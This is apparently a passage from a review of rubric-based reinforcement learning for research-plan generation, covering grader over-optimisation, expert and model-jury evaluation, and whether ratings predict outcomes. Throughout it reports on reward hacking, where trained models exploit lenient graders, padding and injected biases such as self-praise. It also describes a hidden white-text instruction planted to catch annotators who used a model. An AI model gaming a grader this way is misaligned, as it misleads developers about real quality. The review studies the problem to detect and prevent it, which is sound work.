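Imitation, in which the researchers trained the model to reproduce the reference solutions word by word, did worst of all. Prediction error, the usual measure of such training, fell from 1.98 to 1.13 on solutions the model had not seen. But the model had mainly learned the style of the solutions, including their usual first word, and its plans began to ignore requirements stated in the goal. The reference solutions themselves, though vague, had scored 24.1%.

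These comparisons favour the full method because Claude graded the plans by the same scheme of items and guidelines that the full method used in training, while the two reduced versions were trained on only part of it. All the reported scores are also probably a little high, because Goel and colleagues used Claude's validation scores to choose when to stop each run.

As a check on the first problem, three language models compared plans directly, without the rubrics. The judges preferred the full method's plans to those from models trained without specific rubrics in 63.4% of comparisons, and to those from models trained without guidelines in 69.1%. But they judged the full method's plans more feasible in only 16.2% and 28.6% of these comparisons, respectively.

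The method also worked on models from other companies, with the 30B Qwen model as the grader. Google's Gemma-3-4B rose from 12.0% to 16.7%, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B from 4.9% to 18.5%. Llama had the most room to improve because its untrained plans were very vague.

### Over-optimisation and the choice of checkpoint

A training reward is a proxy for the quality developers want, so a model can keep raising the reward after it has stopped improving in any other way. This is called over-optimisation. To check for it, Goel and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet grade the 30B planner's work at intervals during training. Claude did not contribute to the reward, so the planner could not learn to exploit Claude's particular weaknesses.

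For roughly the first 120 steps, the scores from the two graders rose together. After that, scores from the frozen Qwen copy kept rising, but Claude's did not. The grades for each guideline help explain the difference. At the start, plans most often failed for lack of specific detail. Training corrected much of this, but after about step 140 Claude's grades for specificity stopped improving, while Qwen's kept rising. The later plans contained unnecessary details, which Goel and colleagues think may have led the Qwen grader to score them too highly.

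Qwen judged that the plans were becoming more efficient in cost and effort, while Claude judged that they were becoming less efficient. Qwen's rewards did not encourage the planner to keep its plans simple.

The researchers therefore used the model saved at step 100, before the scores diverged, for their main results. The human experts later compared this model's plans with the untrained model's. If the researchers had relied on the training reward, they would have kept training, because it was still rising.

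The right stopping point depends on the run. By Claude's validation scores, it was step 140 for the medical version of the 30B model and step 200 for the 4B model. Claude's judgment was also uncertain, since its overall preferences later matched the majority of the human experts on only half of the goals they compared. A divergence between two graders is a good reason to inspect the plans, but it doesn't establish which grader is right.

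### Exploiting the grader or the rubric

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in more detail on medical and scientific questions. Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing the task better. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the answers against the same rubrics.

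Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training grader newly marked as satisfied and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members judged unsatisfied. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not trend upwards.

Results on HealthBench, an outside test, matched the panel's. The medical model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong grader was still improving when training ended.

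The wrong passes were of three kinds, each about a third of the total. The graders accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, inferred claims that the answer never made, or accepted text that was only roughly on topic. With the tool-documentation rubric, a grader might pass a plan that handles errors but not complex parameters, or infer a stopping rule from a promise to edit "as needed". The strong grader made about a seventh as many of these mistakes as the weak one, with the three kinds in nearly the same proportions.

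Goel and colleagues' choice of grader looks risky. Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a model from the same line, Qwen3-30B-A3B, as a grader. It passed criteria that the panel's majority failed in 37.1% of medical cases and 31.0% of scientific ones, and it almost never failed criteria that the majority passed. But Mahmoud and colleagues used a simpler prompt than Goel and colleagues, who designed theirs to correct this leniency by making the grader list a plan's weaknesses first. The error rates for research plans may therefore be much lower.

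A better grader would not have solved the whole problem. Panel members preferred the medical model trained with the strong grader to the untrained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged the same answers without rubrics. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored about one point higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

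Mahmoud and colleagues suspect the content of the rubrics is responsible. About 90% of the weight was on criteria that reward an answer for including something. Rubric writers can list what a good answer should mention, but not every way an answer might be bloated or subtly false. The model's answers grew longer and made more claims, including more incorrect ones. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, and the researchers trained only one model in each configuration.

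ResearchPlanGen rubrics also consist mostly of things that a plan should include, so they can reward padding. The 750-word limit and the guidelines on flaws and cost probably prevent the worst of it, but a planner can still fit in many unnecessary steps, and the grader was poor at judging cost.

### Finding the problem earlier

Developers of the most capable models may have no stronger grader to check against. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure that needs only the model being trained. They put the rubric in its prompt, have it write ten answers, and calculate how much less probable those answers would be without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the model learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. Within each run, the measure correlated with the panel's scores at 0.91 or higher and peaked within 100 training steps of them. The weak grader's reward never indicated that training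 should stop.

The onset of reward hacking is hard to study because nobody knows all of a grader's biases. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore added known biases in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They gave a model a bonus of 0.5 whenever its answer had a chosen feature, such as particular words or self-praise, and recorded the ordinary rubric score separately. In six of eight experiments, the model learned to exploit the bonus while its ordinary score stalled or fell.

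On instruction-following tasks, the model began to exploit the favoured words at around step 116, a favoured format at step 301 and self-praise at step 478. The more often a feature had accompanied good answers early in training, the sooner the model exploited it. Ordinary learning reinforces features that tend to come with good work, so the model finds the bonus for them sooner. This fits what happened to the research plans. Specific detail usually accompanies a good plan, so a model learning to write plans would find a grader's bias towards detail early.

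A model trained on medical questions without an added bias improved from 42.8 to 47.4 on HealthBench, but with a bonus for self-praise it fell to 36.1. Some of the models harmed by an added bias still did about as well as before on a general test in which a language model compares answers, so a developer who relied on that test could have missed the problem.

Other researchers change the reward itself. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes rubric exploitation as overfitting to one fixed version of the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes grading on a random selection of the criteria at each step, so that a standard template is less likely to score well. It uses the same selection for every answer to a question, because if one plan were graded on seven easy items and another on seven hard ones, the draw would affect their advantages. The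 method would probably help less with a weakness that affects every item, such as the Qwen grader's apparent bias toward detail.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) recommends using programs to check as many criteria as possible and, for each remaining criterion, showing the grading model only the material it needs. A program can count the words in a research plan and check its format, but it can do little to assess the method.

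### PaperGym's two training stages

GRPO gives the planner one number for a whole plan. If a plan has an excellent experiment and a careless budget, the update makes both parts more likely or both less likely. *PaperGym* describes a first stage of training that gives the model feedback on every token.

This stage is called on-policy self-distillation. The model, as the student, writes a plan from the research question alone. The same model, as the teacher, then goes through the student's text with the rubric in view. At each token it produces the probabilities it would have given to the possible next tokens. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's:

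distillation loss = the average, over all tokens in the student's plan, of the distance between the teacher's and the student's next-token probabilities

Suppose the student has written "the framework will stop editing when". If the rubric requires a comparison of consecutive versions, the teacher, which can see the rubric, will give higher probability to words that lead to one. The student learns to do the same, although it can't see the rubric. This stage needs no grader because the teacher doesn't judge whether the plan satisfies the rubric.

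The second stage is GRPO with groups of eight plans. The reward is *PaperGym*'s usual score, with 70% from the specific criteria and 30% from the general guidelines.

A frozen copy of the starting model grades the plans. The 1.7B model was not good enough at grading its own plans, so the 4B model grades them instead. *PaperGym* kept a KL penalty, which Goel and colleagues did not use.

They trained three sizes of Qwen3 on about 10,000 computer-science questions and tested the models on five benchmarks, including ResearchPlanGen's machine-learning goals and the two new PaperGym test sets. DeepSeek-V4-Flash graded the results. The table gives the average score across the five benchmarks.

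| Training | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.24 | 29.72 | 33.74 |
| Imitating reference answers | 23.11 | 30.30 | 32.79 |
| GRPO only | 22.54 | 31.75 | 35.86 |
| Self-distillation only | 25.26 | 32.14 | 35.84 |
| GRPO, then self-distillation | 25.77 | 33.77 | 37.25 |
| Self-distillation, then GRPO | 27.81 | 34.76 | 38.55 |

Training with the two stages in the intended order did best at every model size. It involved more training than either stage alone, but that doesn't seem to explain the result, because the reverse order had the same number of steps and did worse. In a separate test on the 1.7B model, self-distillation alone peaked at about step 200 of 400 and then declined.

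GRPO alone barely helped the smallest model. *PaperGym* attributes this to the model's poor early plans, which differ mostly by chance. The untrained 1.7B model satisfied about one criterion in ten on the new test sets, so a group of eight plans would have contained little to learn from. GRPO would also have magnified the noise when it divided by the small standard deviation of the group's rewards. Self-distillation doesn't depend on differences between plans, and it gives GRPO better plans to compare.

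Two smaller experiments on the 1.7B model tested what to show the teacher and how to weight the specific criteria. On the test of proposed methods, the student scored 14.16 when its teacher saw the rubric and 13.08 when its teacher saw the reference answer. Showing the teacher both was no better than showing it the rubric alone. Unlike a reference answer, a rubric leaves room for more than one solution. A weight of 0.7 for the specific criteria did better than 0.6 or 0.8. The researchers compared these weights on two of the five test sets in their main results, so the main scores on those two sets may be slightly inflated.

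*PaperGym* emphasises that the trained 8B model outscored the much larger Kimi K2.6 on ResearchQA, by 73.48 to 73.19, but ResearchQA doesn't require a plan. On ResearchPlanGen's machine-learning goals, the 8B model scored 23.53 and Kimi K2.6 scored 54.49.

The second stage also shows signs of reward hacking, which the researchers acknowledge. They had three language models compare plans from the trained and untrained 1.7B models without using the rubrics. The trained model won 73.6% of the comparisons after self-distillation alone, but 68.2% after GRPO was added, even though its average benchmark score had risen from 25.26 to 27.81. Its win rate for novel insight rose from 63.2% to 80.0%, but its win rates for scientific soundness and quality of execution fell, the former from 72.0% to 62.1%.

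The researchers give two reasons. Most of the criteria concern the proposed method, so novelty could earn more reward than careful experiments. The model also wrote longer plans to match more criteria, which made the plans more complicated. *PaperGym*'s reward formula has no penalty for length, and an obvious next experiment would be to add a limit like Goel and colleagues'.

### Rewards for revising a plan

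Researchers usually revise a plan after criticism, and two training methods include this step. *DeepInnovator* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a 14B Qwen model to improve a research idea over several drafts. One language model comments on each draft. Another scores each draft alongside the previous one and the idea from the real paper. The reward is the total increase in score from draft to draft.

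Fan and colleagues keep the two models separate so that the planner can't earn a reward by repeating the comments. They also penalise ideas shorter than 3,000 characters or longer than 5,000, because they noticed that length affected the scorer. In their tests, the trained model beat untrained baselines in 80.53% to 93.81% of comparisons.

Rewarding improvement can encourage a model to write a bad first draft, because that leaves more room to improve. A set of drafts that scores 4, 6 and 7 improves by 3 points in total, while a set that scores 2, 5 and 7 improves by 5, although the final ideas are equally good. GRPO would favour the second set. Adding the final draft's score to the reward would reduce this incentive.

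*EvoIdeator* (2026) uses the same nine-item checklist for every question. Five primary items cover scientific matters such as feasibility and risk, and four secondary items cover layout, writing, innovation and length. The grader also writes a specific correction for each item a proposal fails, and the model uses these corrections to revise the proposal. The method omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so a one-item difference in an otherwise uniform group has less influence.

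The reward is meant to prioritize the primary items. A proposal that meets at least four of them earns one point for each primary item it meets and nothing for the secondary ones. Any other proposal earns a point for every item it meets. As printed, this formula can do the opposite of what was intended. A proposal that meets three primary items and all four secondary ones earns 7 points, while a perfect proposal earns 5. If the model revised the first proposal to meet a fourth primary item, its reward would fall from 7 to 4.

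After one round of feedback, the trained 4B model beat Gemini 3 Flash on four of the five primary items and DeepSeek-V3.2 on three. Much of the improvement came from the feedback rather than the training. The untrained model met the requirement for a clear, specific research problem in 5% of its first drafts and 91% of its revisions, compared with 6% and 94% for the trained model. DeepSeek-V3.2 graded these proposals against the checklist used to train the model, and no human expert assessed them.

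## Testing with experts whether the plans improved

Training on rubric rewards makes a model better at satisfying rubrics, so a higher rubric score doesn't show on its own that the plans have improved.

Grading with a different model solves only part of the problem. Claude 4 Sonnet, which checked the planner's progress, did not grade plans for the reward, but it had chosen the ten items in each rubric, including those used for the reward. It also applied the same seven guidelines. If the items and guidelines reward padding or miss something important, every grader that follows them will make the same mistake. In the medical experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, the judges preferred the trained model when they used the rubrics and the untrained one when they did not.

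An independent test needs goals that the model was not trained on, and judges who know the field and compare the plans without the rubric. The judges should not know which model wrote which plan. Carrying out the plans would be an even better test, but neither Goel and colleagues nor *PaperGym* did this.

### Twenty-five experts and 100 goals

The 25 machine-learning experts who rated the rubrics for Goel and colleagues ranged from graduate students to senior practitioners. Their main task was to compare plans by the original Qwen3-30B with plans by the version trained on machine-learning goals. Three experts compared the two plans for each of the 100 test goals. At 45 minutes per comparison, the study took 225 hours, an average of nine per expert. Because of the cost, the researchers ran the study only once, on the finished model.

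The experts saw the plans labeled A and B. They chose the better plan on five criteria and scored each plan from 1 to 10 for how useful it would be to an average graduate student who had to carry it out. They read the rubric only after answering these questions, and were instructed not to change their earlier answers.

In a pilot, one annotator used a language model to do the work. The researchers then hid instructions in white text in the guidelines to catch anyone who pasted the task into a model. One hidden line told language models to prefer plan A.

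The experts preferred the trained model's plans in 70.0% of the annotations, with a margin of error of 5.3 percentage points. The mean score rose from 7.31 for the untrained model's plans to 7.89 for the trained model's. On the experts' scale, a 6 meant a useful reference that was sometimes vague or mistaken, and an 8 meant a clear plan with only minor mistakes, so the untrained model's plans were already fairly good.

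| Criterion | Trained model's plan preferred |
|---|---|
| Overall usefulness | 70.0% |
| Addresses the goal's requirements | 77.1% |
| Likely research outcomes | 73.4% |
| Soundness | 72.5% |
| Clarity about what to do, how and why | 43.7% |
| Feasibility | 36.4% |

Feasibility here meant avoiding unnecessary steps and complexity. The loss in feasibility fits the training grader's known weakness in judging efficiency. Three stronger models that graded the finished plans also rated them worse on cost and effort, though better on most other guidelines.

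The loss on clarity is harder to explain, since training made the plans more specific and the experts often called the untrained plans vague. Perhaps the trained model fits more experiments into the same 750 words, which leaves fewer to explain each one.

Goel and colleagues point out that scientists can remove the unnecessary steps themselves. An experienced researcher probably could, but the experts scored the plans with an average graduate student in mind, who might not know which steps to remove and could spend weeks on an unnecessary experiment.

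### How much the experts agreed with each other

All three experts chose the same plan for only 33 of the 100 goals. They chose the trained model's plan for 31 of these and the untrained model's plan for two.

This is about as much unanimity as there would be if each expert had independently picked the trained plan with a probability of 70% on every goal. In that case, about 37 goals would have had unanimous verdicts, 34 for the trained plan and 3 against it. Tied scores may have lowered the actual number somewhat. The experts' combined verdict is good evidence that the trained model is better on average, but a two-to-one vote on a particular goal is weak evidence of which plan was better.

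### Cohen's kappa and the model jury

Experts are too expensive for routine use, so Goel and colleagues tested whether a jury of three language models could replace them. The models compared the same pairs of plans under the same guidelines, and the jury's majority verdict matched the experts' on 69.2% of the goals.

That figure is hard to interpret alone, because two judges who both usually favour the trained model will often agree by accident. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

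kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two would agree if each kept its overall preference but chose at random on each goal. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The jury's kappa was 0.297, which implies a chance agreement of about 56%:

(0.692 − 0.562) ÷ (1 − 0.562) = 0.297

| Judge | Agreement with most experts | Kappa |
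|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Thinking | 75.3% | 0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.9% | 0.27 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 50.0% | 0.08 |
| Majority of the three | 69.2% | 0.30 |

GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini agreed with the experts almost equally often, but Gemini favoured the trained model more heavily, so more of its agreement could have come from chance. If there were no ties, a judge that always chose the trained plan would have matched the experts' majority on about 81 of the 100 goals, more than any of the real judges, but its kappa would be 0.

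A kappa of 0.297 is low, with a margin of error of about 0.2 either way, but it still gives some support to comparisons over many plans. If the jury's mistakes are mostly random, they will largely cancel over hundreds of goals, and the jury did favour the same model as the experts on machine-learning goals. However, comparing more plans would not remove a bias shared by the judges.

The kappa is too low to rely on the jury's verdicts on single plans. About three times in ten, a researcher who used the jury to choose between two plans would get the one that most experts rejected. Disagreement among the experts explains part of this, because no judge can reliably match a majority that a different third expert might have changed.

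Agreement on individual rubric items was lower still, with a kappa of 0.14 for the trained model's plans and 0.16 for the untrained model's. The main reason is that the experts were lenient. They were told to fail an item if the plan broke even one of the seven guidelines, but they passed 79.8% of the items for the trained model and 73.8% for the untrained one. Of the items that most experts passed, GPT-5-Thinking passed only 22% to 29% and Gemini 45% to 49%. Because the experts did not apply the standard they were given, this gap does not show whether they or the model graders were right, unlike an error rate for a replication judge.

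### Medicine, arXiv and transfer between fields

Goel and colleagues also trained one version of the model on medical goals and another on goals from arXiv preprints. No experts assessed the plans from these two versions. The table gives the average share of rubric items the plans satisfied, calculated from the published scores of the three jury models.

| Training goals | Machine-learning test | arXiv test | Medical test |
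|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.6% | 27.3% | 39.6% |
| Machine learning | 31.4% | 31.2% | 41.2% |
| arXiv | Unclear | 30.6% | 40.9% |
| Medicine | 29.8% | 32.1% | 45.0% |

The paper gives the same three scores for the arXiv-trained model on both the machine-learning and the arXiv tests. This is probably a copying error, so one of the two sets of scores is unclear.

The abstract reports relative improvements of 12% to 22%, while the results section gives 10% to 15%. The published scores fit the abstract better, with gains of about 23% for machine learning, 14% for medicine and 12% for arXiv when each model is tested in its own field.

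Relative gains also look larger when the grader is strict. On machine learning, the jury's average rose by 5.8 percentage points, a relative gain of 23%. The experts' pass rate on their 100 goals rose by 6.0 points, but from a much higher starting point, so the relative gain was only 8%.

Training in one field helped in others. The medical model even outscored the arXiv model on arXiv goals. Goel and colleagues speculate that this may be because many preprints have not been peer reviewed and are of lower quality. Transfer to medicine was much weaker, with the other two models each gaining less than two points.

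The researchers conclude that the models learn what is generally desirable in a research plan. That may be true, but because the seven guidelines are the same in every field, a model that had learned only how to satisfy a grader applying them would also score higher across fields.

The results are less encouraging when the jury compares plans directly, without the rubrics. The table shows how often each judge preferred the plan from the model trained in that field over the untrained model's plan.

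| Judge | Machine learning | arXiv | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Thinking | 62.2% | 55.9% | 60.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% | 64.8% | 69.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 51.8% | 29.3% | 28.5% |
| Average | 64.7% | 50.0% | 52.8% |

The average preference almost disappears outside machine learning. Claude gave the medical model a higher rubric score than the untrained model (43.5% against 38.8%), but preferred the medical model's plans in fewer than 30% of comparisons.

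Claude's disagreement is weak evidence against the training, because its preferences matched the machine-learning experts' barely more often than chance. But nobody knows whether it is equally unreliable on medical plans. A few dozen comparisons by doctors and medical researchers would be more informative than more grading by the same three models.

### PaperGym's model judges

*PaperGym* reports how well its graders agree with each other, but not how well they agree with people. Four models each graded plans five times. Each model's grades were highly consistent across runs, and the stronger models graded more strictly. Qwen3-8B gave the same pass-or-fail verdict as the much larger Kimi K2.6 on nearly 80% of criteria.

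This is raw agreement, not corrected for chance. If two graders each passed 20% of the criteria, they would agree 68% of the time by chance, so 80% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.375.

The "expert judges" in *PaperGym* are three language models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1. They compared whole plans from three versions of Qwen3-1.7B on 685 machine-learning goals, without seeing the rubrics or knowing which version wrote which plan. The version trained on PaperGym's data won 58.1% of these comparisons. The version trained on another rubric dataset, RubricHub Science, won 28.2%, and the untrained model won 13.7%.

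The random labels and the absence of rubrics make this a better test than the benchmark scores. But in the study that did include experts, one strong model agreed with them moderately well and another hardly at all, and nobody has checked how well these three judges agree with experts.

### What happened when researchers carried out AI-written ideas

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) provides the closest evidence on whether ratings of a written plan predict its results. The ratings came from experts, not rubrics. The rated ideas were new prompting techniques for language models, 24 from an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 19 from human researchers.

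The study randomly assigned each idea to one of 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours carrying it out and writing a short paper. They could change experimental details, such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Expert reviewers then scored the code and papers without knowing where the ideas came from. A similar group had already scored the written ideas. All scores are out of 10.

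| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

On every measure, the AI ideas scored higher than the others before the work and lower afterwards. Their final deficit could be due to chance, since it was not statistically significant when the researchers counted each idea once. However, their scores fell more than the others' did, and this difference was significant on all four measures. For most measures, an idea's score before the work was only weakly correlated with its score afterwards.

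Reviewers of the written ideas had often assumed the method would work. Reviewers of the finished papers could see when it didn't, and they also noticed missing baselines and high computing costs that the first group had mostly overlooked. Six of the AI ideas called for evaluations by people, which the researchers replaced with automatic ones to save time and money. For one of these ideas, the promised ratings from native speakers had been a main reason for the reviewers' early enthusiasm. Leaving out these six ideas did not change the conclusions.

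Goel and colleagues' experts made the same kind of forecast when they judged that the trained model's plans would lead to better outcomes. Their forecast may be more reliable because they compared plans from two versions of one model, which could be overoptimistic in similar ways. But the trained model's plans were also more complicated, and Si and colleagues found that reviewers tend to miss practical problems until someone has carried out the research.

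Rubric scores have predicted outcomes to some extent in other tasks. Gerek and colleagues found that, among code changes for the same programming task, those that passed the tests usually had higher rubric scores than those that failed, even though the judge never ran the code. They do not claim that the size of a score difference is meaningful. In the single-cell biology benchmark by Diks and colleagues, Opus 4.8 had a slightly higher mean rubric score with one agent scaffold but reached the right answer more often with another. Both studies graded work that an agent had already done, and a plan gives the grader less evidence.

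A direct test would have researchers carry out both plans for the same goal and give the results to reviewers who don't know which model wrote which plan. At 103 hours per plan, 100 goals would take 20,600 hours, about 92 times as long as the expert study. Twenty goals would take about as much work as the study by Si and colleagues, but would probably be too few. If the plans were equally good, the trained model would still win at least 14 of the 20 by chance about 6% of the time. AI agents could do the work more cheaply, but each plan would need several runs to tell a bad plan from a bad attempt at carrying it out.
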